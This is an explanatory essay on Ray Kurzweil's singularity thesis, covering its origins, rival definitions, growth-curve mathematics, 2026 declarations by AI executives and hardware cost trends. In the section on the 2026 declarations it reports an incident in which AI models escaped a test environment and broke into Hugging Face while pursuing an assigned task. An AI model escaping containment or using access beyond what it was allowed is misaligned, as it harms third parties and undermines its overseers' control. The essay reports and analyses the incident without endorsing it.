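# Kurzweil's singularity thesis and rival predictions of how technology will alter humanity

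## Where the idea of a singularity came from

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history caused by accelerating technology. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029. He expects that by 2045 people will have merged with their machines and multiplied their own intelligence about a millionfold. He calls this second change the singularity. Other writers use the word differently, and most parts of Kurzweil's forecast are older than his books.

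### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and pioneer of electronic computing who died in February 1957. Its author was the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, his friend of 25 years. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in a single sentence of a long memoir and did not make clear which of the two men chose the word. Mathematicians use it for a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, the function 1/x has a singularity at zero, because it has no value there and grows without limit nearby. Ulam also wrote that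 most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but that the new calamity he thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

The British statistician I. J. Good added thinking machines, which Ulam's sentence had not mentioned. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, so that it would be the last invention people need ever make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", an accurate guess about the kind of AI that eventually succeeded.

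Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, linked the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The first printed use was in a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, since nobody can see past either. In the same interview, Vinge said that von Neumann seemed to be talking about ordinary progress going very fast, whereas his own idea required something smarter than people to cause the change.

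The idea still lacked a method for predicting when a singularity would happen. The roboticist Hans Moravec provided one in *Mind Children* (1988), a book about machines as humanity's successors. He estimated how much computation a human brain performs, then extended the trend in computer hardware to find the year when computers would match it. He predicted that the necessary computing power would exist before 2010.

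Vinge (1993) relied on the same hardware trend in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge noted the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising such things within thirty years. To avoid the same charge, Vinge gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

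### Kurzweil's career and books

Kurzweil worked as an inventor before he became a forecaster. Born in New York in 1948, he appeared on national television at 17 to play a piano piece composed by a computer he had built, and then studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In 1974 he started a company that developed the first software that could read print in any normal font. Two years later he introduced a tabletop machine that scanned a page and read it aloud to blind people. The musician Stevie Wonder bought the first production model, and a later conversation with Wonder led to the Kurzweil K250, a 1984 synthesizer that imitated a grand piano and other instruments. Kurzweil introduced a speech recognition program in 1987, and Google hired him in 2012 to work on language understanding.

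Kurzweil's reading machine needed two new technologies, the flatbed scanner and the speech synthesizer. This kind of dependence led him to conclude that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so an inventor needs to know what components will cost several years ahead. In a 1991 interview that TechRadar revisited in *Ray Kurzweil's 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today*, he already attributed the spread of digital sound, speech and pictures to the falling price of electronics. The singularity thesis extends this reasoning from products to all of human life.

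Kurzweil set out most of his thesis in four books. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) was mainly a history of AI, with some forecasts and essays by other researchers. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he presented a general theory of accelerating change, covering both biological evolution and technology, and began to defend 2029 as the year of human-level machines. He also expected human thought to merge with machine intelligence by the end of the twenty-first century. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) introduced 2045 as the date of the singularity. The economist John Quiggin reviewed that book at the time and republished the review two decades later. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) summarised the claim as an almost instantaneous change in what it means to be human, brought about by AI together with biotechnology that re-engineers bodies and minds. *The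 Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) largely restated the thesis, with more on how the merger might work and on much longer lives.

Kurzweil has kept both dates, 2029 and 2045, throughout. Worth's *The Accelerationist and the Steward*, a magazine report on a talk Kurzweil gave in April 2026, recounts that a conference at Stanford met to assess the 1999 prediction, and that the consensus there was a hundred years. In 2024 Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that most people now expected the prediction to come true before 2029. He said it probably would, but he saw no reason to change the forecast, and he was "sticking with that prediction" for 2045. In September 2026 the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, that he still held to both years. A book called *AGI Is Here!* is due in January 2029.

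Other dates have shifted more. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) gives 2030 as the book's date for longevity escape velocity, when medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil '70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports that Kurzweil gave the date as "roughly 2032" in an October 2025 lecture.

### The thesis as four claims

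Kurzweil usually presents the forecast as one continuous story. It contains at least four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

1. Computing improves exponentially, and will go on doing so. Kurzweil's standard measure is price-performance, meaning how much computation a fixed sum of money buys.
2. Machines match human intelligence by 2029.
3. People merge with machines by 2045. In the MIT lecture Kurzweil described molecule-sized robots that enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to remote computers, after which intelligence grows a millionfold.
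4. The result is good for people.

Anyone can check the claim about computing against prices and machine speeds. The prediction of human-level machines also assumes that enough cheap computation will produce intelligence, either alone or with some discovery that price trends cannot show. The merger of humans and machines depends on medicine and on devices inside living brains, so it could fail even if machines became far more intelligent than people. Whether the outcome is good is partly a question of values and politics.

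Some people have accepted parts of the singularity thesis and rejected others. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence by 2030 and thought the era after it might be "pretty bad", with human extinction among the possibilities. Al Gore, the former US vice president, spoke at the same conference as Kurzweil in April 2026 and, Worth reported, agreed with him about the trajectory. Gore disputed that the benefits would follow without anyone guiding it. Kurzweil told the MIT audience that the threats from AI are real, and he expects defences to keep up with them.

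The 2029 claim also depends on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined. AGI is a machine that matches people across the full range of intellectual work, so a program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats everyone. Kurzweil's wording has varied. In 2005 his milestone for 2029 was the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. In PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, he is quoted calling AGI "a little bit different" from human-level intelligence, which he took to mean matching the most skilled people in a particular domain, and he gave 2029 for both. The South Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*, reported that Kurzweil conceded the definition of AGI may be vague but was certain it will arrive by 2029 at the latest. Those two statements are hard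 to reconcile, because a machine could meet one of these standards years before another.

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Vinge distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is a human-equivalent mind running much faster, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which is qualitatively better. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight.

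### Three kinds of growth

Much of the argument over Kurzweil is about the shape of a growth curve. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by a constant factor in each equal period, so the doubling time never changes. If the quantity starts at x₀ and doubles every T years, after t years it is x₀ · 2^(t/T). In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a limit.

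All three curves in the table start at 1. The exponential doubles every period. The hyperbola is 10/(10 − t), where t is the number of periods. The logistic curve grows at almost the same rate as the exponential at first but has a limit of 1,000.

| Period | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.67 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 2.5 | 60.2 |
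| 8 | 256 | 5 | 204 |
| 9 | 512 | 10 | 339 |
| 10 | 1,024 | no finite value | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | none | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | none | 943 |

The hyperbola appears to grow the least of the three for nearly the whole run. Its first doubling takes 5 periods, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and these endlessly halving intervals add up to exactly 10. It overtakes the exponential only in the last hundredth of a period before period 10, where it grows without limit. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. An exponential has no singularity, because its value is finite at every date, including 2045, and no year on the curve is special. A forecaster who dates a singularity from an exponential therefore has to choose a threshold on other grounds, such as a millionfold gain, which takes about 20 doublings.

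Kurzweil's charts nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the logarithm of the exponential formula gives log x = log x₀ + (t/T) · log 2. This is linear in t, so the graph is a straight line whose slope depends on the doubling time T. On the same scale, a hyperbola bends upwards and a logistic curve levels off. Kurzweil's best-known chart, as Worth described it, plots instructions per second per dollar since 1939 and shows a roughly straight line that rises by a factor of 75 quadrillion. That is about 56 doublings, or one every year and a half.

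If computing power doubles steadily, even a large error in estimating how far computers lag behind the brain shifts the predicted date relatively little. At a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence that Vinge described, one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Another suspected that hardware might be short by a factor of ten billion. With a doubling every year and a half, the first gap takes about 15 years to close and the second about 50, so estimates that differ by a factor of ten million give dates only 35 years apart. This tolerance for error is a strength of Moravec's method, provided that the doubling rate stays constant.

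Early data cannot show whether growth will level off. A logistic curve grows at the exponential's rate multiplied by (1 − x/K), where K is the limit, and while x is a tiny fraction of K that factor is almost exactly 1. At period 4 in the table the two curves differ by about 1.5 per cent, less than the error in most historical measurements of computer prices. The early points also do not reveal where the limit lies. With a limit of one million instead of 1,000, the figure at period 6 would be 64.0 instead of 60.2, and the bend would come ten doublings later, or 15 years at Kurzweil's pace.

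Evidence about the limit on hardware performance has to come from physics, economics or the difficulty of the engineering, not from the performance curve itself. In 1993, Vinge described a possible engineering limit. If people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have very powerful machines but no runaway progress.

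## What "singularity" has been used to mean

Most people who predict a singularity mean a change in human history, not the mathematical kind of singularity, in which some quantity reaches infinity. They define that change differently, so two people who accept the same facts about AI can still disagree about whether the singularity has begun.

### Three schools

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the main uses of the word into three schools of thought. He gave each a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

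Kurzweil is the leading advocate of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technology speeds up its own development, so people who expect the next few decades to bring only as much change as the last few will be wrong. The strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

Yudkowsky named Vinge as the advocate of the event horizon view. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology produces something smarter, the future will differ in kind, not just have more gadgets. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because only someone at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind could know what it would do.

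The intelligence explosion is the school of Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter minds can work on the next improvement. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises far beyond the human level before physical limits stop it.

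The three core claims are compatible and support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computer hardware to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because the forecaster confidently describes a world that superhuman minds have shaped. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because the forecaster assumes that superhuman designers will improve hardware no faster than human ones did. Yudkowsky had earlier illustrated how much faster they might be, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quoted in an email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). In his example, human-level computers take over speeding up computers, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before because the designers now think twice as fast. This growth is hyperbolic,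 and if the first doubling takes two years, the formula reaches infinity after four. Yudkowsky meant this as an illustration of feedback, not as a forecast.

The ideas of an event horizon and an intelligence explosion conflict less sharply. Anyone who expects the explosion to end in superintelligence is making a prediction about the time after superhuman minds appear, but only about how fast those minds improve, not what they do.

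### Sandberg's nine meanings

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, lists nine meanings of the term found in the literature. The last column of the table, added here, shows whether each meaning requires a mind smarter than people.

| Meaning | What happens | Needs superhuman minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | No |
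| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Yes |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates a smarter-than-human mind, at whatever pace | Yes |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | Not necessarily |
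| Phase transition | Life shifts to a new form of organisation, for example when posthumans succeed humanity | Not necessarily |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth on an S-curve stops speeding up and begins to slow down | No |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date | No |

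Only infinite progress involves a mathematical singularity, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who think it plausible. Critics who dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible are therefore attacking a view that almost nobody holds. The inflexion point is close to the opposite of what Kurzweil predicts. The logistic curve described earlier reaches its inflexion point at about period 10, when the quantity is half its limit of 1,000. From about then on, extrapolating an exponential gives badly wrong results.

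Writers who agree on what "singularity" means can still disagree about its scale and speed. It might be local, with one system or a small group pulling far ahead, or it might involve the whole world economy. It might take hours or generations. Sandberg also described a version without acceleration, in which human intelligence stays constant at X while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y = a + bt. For a long time machines seem hopeless, because people barely notice differences between levels of ability far below their own. When machines reach the narrow range of human ability, they pass everyone within a short time, which looks like a sudden leap even though their rate of improvement hasn't changed.

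### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) identifies two conditions common to all the accounts, which it treats as jointly necessary and sufficient. Some quantity must grow at an accelerating rate, and that growth must lead to a discontinuity, meaning a turning point in human history. The quantity can be computation per dollar, economic output or the spacing of evolutionary milestones. The book also distinguishes two scenarios that often go under one name, one in which software becomes superintelligent and one in which people enhance themselves into a posthuman species.

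Four years later, Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, added superintelligence as a third condition, so an economic take-off without any superhuman mind could meet the 2012 conditions but not the 2016 ones. Sandberg's straight-line case meets neither version because nothing in it accelerates, yet most people would surely call it a singularity if machines overtook humans in a few years. The conditions therefore work poorly as a definition. They are more useful as a list of details that a forecaster has to specify before anyone can test the forecast.

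In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) defined the singularity hypothesis in order to argue against it. The quantity that grows is the general intelligence of AI systems that improve themselves, and the discontinuity comes when the world's fate rests with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad pointed out that "accelerating" growth has two meanings. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, because each year adds more than the year before, but not in relative terms, because the percentage gain stays the same. It can also be slow. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, compared with about 20 years if it doubled every two years. Thorstad noted that most authors who model an intelligence explosion therefore assume faster-than-exponential growth.

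### Kurzweil's own definitions

Kurzweil has defined the singularity in several ways. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, introduces it as "a future period" of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life (quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*). In the questions and answers that accompany the book, he described tiny robots in the brain, much longer lives and a merger of people with their technology, but called these "just the precursor" to the singularity. The singularity itself would come when machines redesigned themselves so fast that unenhanced human intelligence could no longer follow. He also quantified it, predicting that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In recent interviews and talks, he instead uses the term for the merger itself, which he says will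 increase people's own intelligence a millionfold.

These definitions refer to different events, even on Kurzweil's figures. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a set of notes by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs the calculation behind 2045. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would add at least 10²⁶ computations per second. Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains combined is also 10²⁶. On this measure, machines would match humanity's total brain capacity more than a decade before the singularity.

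In Kurzweil's projection, 1,000 dollars buys 10²⁶ computations per second by the mid-2040s, and a trillion-dollar budget buys a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil chose that multiple as his threshold for the singularity, but a different one would move the date only a little. On these figures, computing power rises a billionfold in about 14 years, so a threshold a thousand times lower would bring the date forward by about five years.

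Whether people can follow technological progress depends on whether their own abilities grow with it. In the 1998 debate among Finney and colleagues, Vinge agreed that a person who became more than human would experience the singularity as a horizon, which recedes as one approaches it. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and doubted that a person would remain the same person through it. Another participant, Michael Lorrey, concluded instead that if understanding grows along with technology, nobody ever reaches the singularity.

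### Can people predict a more intelligent mind?

Vinge came to his idea through a story he wanted to write but could not, about a human with technologically amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, opens with his recollection that the editor John Campbell rejected an attempt at such a story because nobody could write it. By 1993 Vinge was describing the singularity as the point "where our models must be discarded". He thought science fiction writers had noticed it first, because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something unknowable within decades rather than millions of years.

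Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, offers a way to test the claim. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could have played as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they must have been unable to predict each move, though they could still predict that it would beat them.

*Vingean uncertainty* makes the distinction precise by comparing Deep Blue with an imaginary random player. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an onlooker, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5 per cent. A second machine picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The onlooker has identical expectations about each machine's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, the onlooker has probably overlooked something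 good about it, whereas the same move by the random player is probably a blunder. The onlooker knows which outcome Deep Blue's programmers built it to reach, and that it is very good at reaching it.

So the strong event horizon claim, as Yudkowsky stated it, is false. Superior intelligence makes particular actions harder to foresee, but it can make the result easier to foresee when the goal is known. Chess is a favourable case, though, because the goal is fixed and public and the game is isolated from the rest of the world. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, pointed out that a novice who cannot imagine what a strong program might do on the board still knows that it will not knock the board over. A superhuman mind acting in the wider world would not be confined in this way, and people might be unsure of its goals.

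In the 1998 debate, Hal Finney took up the common comparison between people facing a superhuman mind and insects facing people. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but it avoids large animals, which also protects it from humans. Lice and cockroaches do well living among people. By analogy, people might correctly predict a few simple things about far more intelligent beings, though they could still miss some dangers, just as a cockroach cannot anticipate insecticide.

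Vinge's position in that debate was milder than the claim Yudkowsky later attributed to the school. He reduced it to two statements: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He thought the most likely outcome was a very rapid take-off, and the second most likely was no singularity at all, because engineers would fail to manage the complexity of software. Hanson, who had tried to focus the discussion on Vinge's concept, replied that this seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. His complaint is fair, because the milder version, though much easier to defend, contains very few predictions.

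### The declarations of 2026

AISafety.info, an introductory site about AI risk, describes the word "singularity" as inconsistent and no longer much used among researchers who work on aligning AI with human intentions. Company leaders nonetheless used it in 2026. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" (Shivam, *AI singularity explained*). Elon Musk wrote on 22 July that "We are in the Singularity". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used nearly the same words in a podcast released three days later, and *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) quoted him as saying he had waited for it his whole life. In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told an audience at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that "The singularity is here" (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

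The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in July, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, that as far as he knew, none of these executives had defined the term. The nearest thing to a definition is an essay from the previous year, *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). Altman began, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and added that it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. He later wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly", and described progress as a single smooth exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

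In the sense of accelerating change, all four statements can be true. Shivam cited a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. By that measure, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at least half the time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. An exponential curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind from every point on it, however, so Altman could have written the same sentence decades earlier. A smooth curve also lacks the discontinuity that Eden and colleagues considered essential. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objected, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, and that phrase describes this sense more exactly.

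Altman's talk of an event horizon fits badly with the strong claim about prediction. In the same essay he forecast what AI would do in particular years and expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. Marcus, too, denied that the future had become impossible to foresee. However, a black hole's horizon not only blocks the view but also prevents anything that crosses it from returning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the comparison in this second sense. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him as saying that someone who falls past the horizon is cut off from the rest of the universe forever, while everything "still seems the same as before". If Altman meant a point of no return, the normality of daily life in 2026 is not evidence for or against his claim, which nobody can check yet.

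People had clearly not merged with machines by 2026. Altman expected the merger to be slow, and Kurzweil puts it nearly two decades after 2026.

Several people also used "singularity" to mean loss of human control, a sense that appears in neither Yudkowsky's schools nor Sandberg's list. A few days before Altman's podcast appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The author James Barrat agreed with Altman that the singularity had arrived and cited the break-in as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". Marcus replied that a person at OpenAI had started the test without the usual safeguards, and that people could still switch such systems off. The models had been pursuing a task that people gave them, and Brian Jackson, an industry analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman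 thinks the singularity is already here*, that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself.

Good's standard requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity. Axios quoted Musk as calling AI "already superhuman at many things", a much weaker claim. Marcus listed ten achievements that a machine as good as the best humans should manage, and judged that current AI could manage no more than two. That count could go out of date within months, but a machine that still falls short of people at even one intellectual activity does not meet Good's standard.

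The declarations have the most substance if "singularity" means an intelligence explosion. Clark described a loop in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these allow more capable AI. This is the core claim of the intelligence explosion school, though people remain part of the loop. Altman called the present state "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI system that rewrites its own code without help. Bostrom saw "first stirrings" but thought current systems still couldn't keep learning from experience. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been crossed, because a month earlier Altman had expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Hassabis's "foothills" is the easiest statement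 to defend because it places the singularity in the future, and Marcus called it the "safer" wording.

The strong claim requires a working loop in which each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement instead sets off one only half its size, an initial gain of one unit leads to another half, then a quarter, and the total never exceeds two units. Research would speed up for a while and then settle down. Early on, a loop that meets the requirement and one that falls short would both look like the one Clark described.

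## The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's dates depend on a feedback loop in which each advance in technology gives human engineers better tools for making the next one. This loop is slower than one in which machines redesign themselves, which his dates do not require. Kurzweil calls the result the law of accelerating returns. The best evidence for the law is the falling price of computing, where its predictions are also easiest to check.

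### The argument in steps

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that forecasters underestimate future progress because they judge the speed of change by their own recent past. A short stretch of an exponential looks nearly straight, so they expect the next hundred years to bring a hundred years of progress at today's pace. Kurzweil thought the pace was doubling about every decade, and expected the twenty-first century to bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A pace that doubles exactly once a decade gives about 14,800 years. Kurzweil's figure is higher, presumably because he also thought the acceleration was speeding up. Neither number can be tested, because there is no unit for "a year of progress". Kurzweil based his detailed argument on computing power per dollar, which can be measured.

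Kurzweil's argument starts from feedback, in which each generation of technology helps build the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, when Kurzweil restated the law for Edge's *What's Your Law?*, they were using computers to work out many details of the next generation. Spending adds a second feedback, because people spend more on improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective.

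Kurzweil accepts that progress with any one method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. He argues that a new paradigm then takes over and overall growth continues. Computing had passed through five paradigms by 2001: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to follow.

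A series of S-curves produces exponential growth only if each new technology improves enough on the last and arrives on time. If each technology's ceiling is a thousand times higher than the one before, and a new technology matures every 15 years, computing power doubles about every year and a half. If the gaps lengthen to 20 years and then 30, each technology still brings a thousandfold improvement, but the doubling time grows to about two years and then three, so growth is no longer exponential. Feedback is a reason to expect new technologies, but it does not determine when they will arrive.

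As evidence that they arrived on time, Kurzweil charted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. The growth was therefore faster than exponential. He saw the same acceleration in biological evolution, which he regards as an earlier part of the same process.

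### The mathematical model

The essay contains a small model of the feedback. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so W = W₀ · e^(abt), and V grows in the same way. This is ordinary exponential growth with a doubling time of 0.69/(ab). If ab is 0.46 per year, computing power doubles every year and a half indefinitely.

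To explain why the doubling time had shrunk, Kurzweil added spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially as N₀ · e^(kt). The world now learns from all the computing it buys, so dW/dt = bNV = abN₀ · e^(kt) · W. The growth rate is no longer constant, because it rises in proportion to spending. The solution is

W = W₀ · exp[(abN₀/k) · (e^(kt) − 1)]

which has an exponential inside an exponential, and is therefore called a double exponential. If spending doubles every ten years, a doubling time of three years falls to 18 months after a decade and to nine months after two. The value still stays finite at every date. The solution printed in the essay is slightly wrong, since it simplifies to a formula with t² in the exponent, where the growth rate rises only in a straight line. The slip does not affect Kurzweil's dates, which come from a true double exponential that he fitted to the historical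 data:

computations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This gives 0.00001 computations per second in 1900, 2.5 billion in 2000 and about 10¹⁶ in 2023. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023.

The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that computing power is exactly proportional to knowledge. With spending constant, if computing power rises only with the square root of knowledge, because the easy improvements come first, it grows linearly over time. If it rises with the square of knowledge, its growth is hyperbolic. Kurzweil called proportionality conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects. For example, a better circuit, a better wiring method and a better processor design each speed up the whole machine. Innovations do combine this way once people have them, but each new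 one may still take more knowledge to find than the last.

### The calculation behind 2045

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of all human brains around 2049. In his 2005 book, he moved the date to the mid-2040s. A world budget of $1 trillion a year would then buy 10³⁵ computations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which Kurzweil took as the threshold for the singularity.

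The growth leading up to that point is the demanding part. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. Reaching 10²⁶ from there in 14 years takes about 30 doublings, or one in less than every six months. AI Impacts notes that the book also gives a range for the early 2030s, with an upper end a thousand times higher. Starting from that upper end, about 20 doublings remain, or one roughly every eight months. In 2024 Kurzweil put the current doubling time at 16 months.

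AI Impacts also found a smaller gap. The calculation compares the brains alive in a given year with the computers made that year, leaving out older computers that would still be running. If hardware lasts only a few years, including them changes the result by a small multiple, which hardly matters next to a factor of a billion.

### Has computing kept to the curve?

Kurzweil's own later figures show that the acceleration stopped. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he calculates that computing per dollar improved 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, or one doubling every 18 months. He also reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when his 2005 book came out, whereas his 2001 formula gives a gain of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. In 2001 he stressed that the data curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, as a double exponential does, but in 2024 he described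 the line as roughly straight.

Other measurements vary with the kind of chip. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, the economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) matched standard speed tests of central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, to their prices. They also examined graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once and became the main hardware for AI. The research group Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money spent on them. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports a longer historical series that Epoch AI used as a comparison. The table converts all the results to the same units, since Coyle and Hampton state their rates as base-10 logarithms.

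| Period | Hardware | Source | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–2001 | Computers | Pplware | 1.51× | 1.7 years |
| 2000–2005 | CPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 1.57× | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 1.23× | 3.4 years |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 1.03× | 21 years |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 1.39× | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 1.21× | 3.7 years |
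| 2005–2023 | Best available | Kurzweil | 1.68× | 1.3 years |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips | Epoch AI | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so manufacturers could double the number on a chip without making it hotter. CPU progress slowed when this stopped being true, because heat prevented engineers from raising clock speeds further. The near-standstill in computing costs after 2015 is partly the result of one of Coyle and Hampton's four tests, in which computing became more expensive, perhaps because demand for that kind of performance was growing. Without that test, the cost still fell by only about 9 per cent a year.

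The recent figure for AI chips is almost the same as the average for 1940 to 2001. That is impressive for a trend more than eighty years old, and it supports Kurzweil's claim that computing can outlast any one kind of hardware, but not the double exponential. The gain has also been uneven. Epoch AI found that price-performance rose only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The estimate uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, still gives 1.7 years as the current doubling time.

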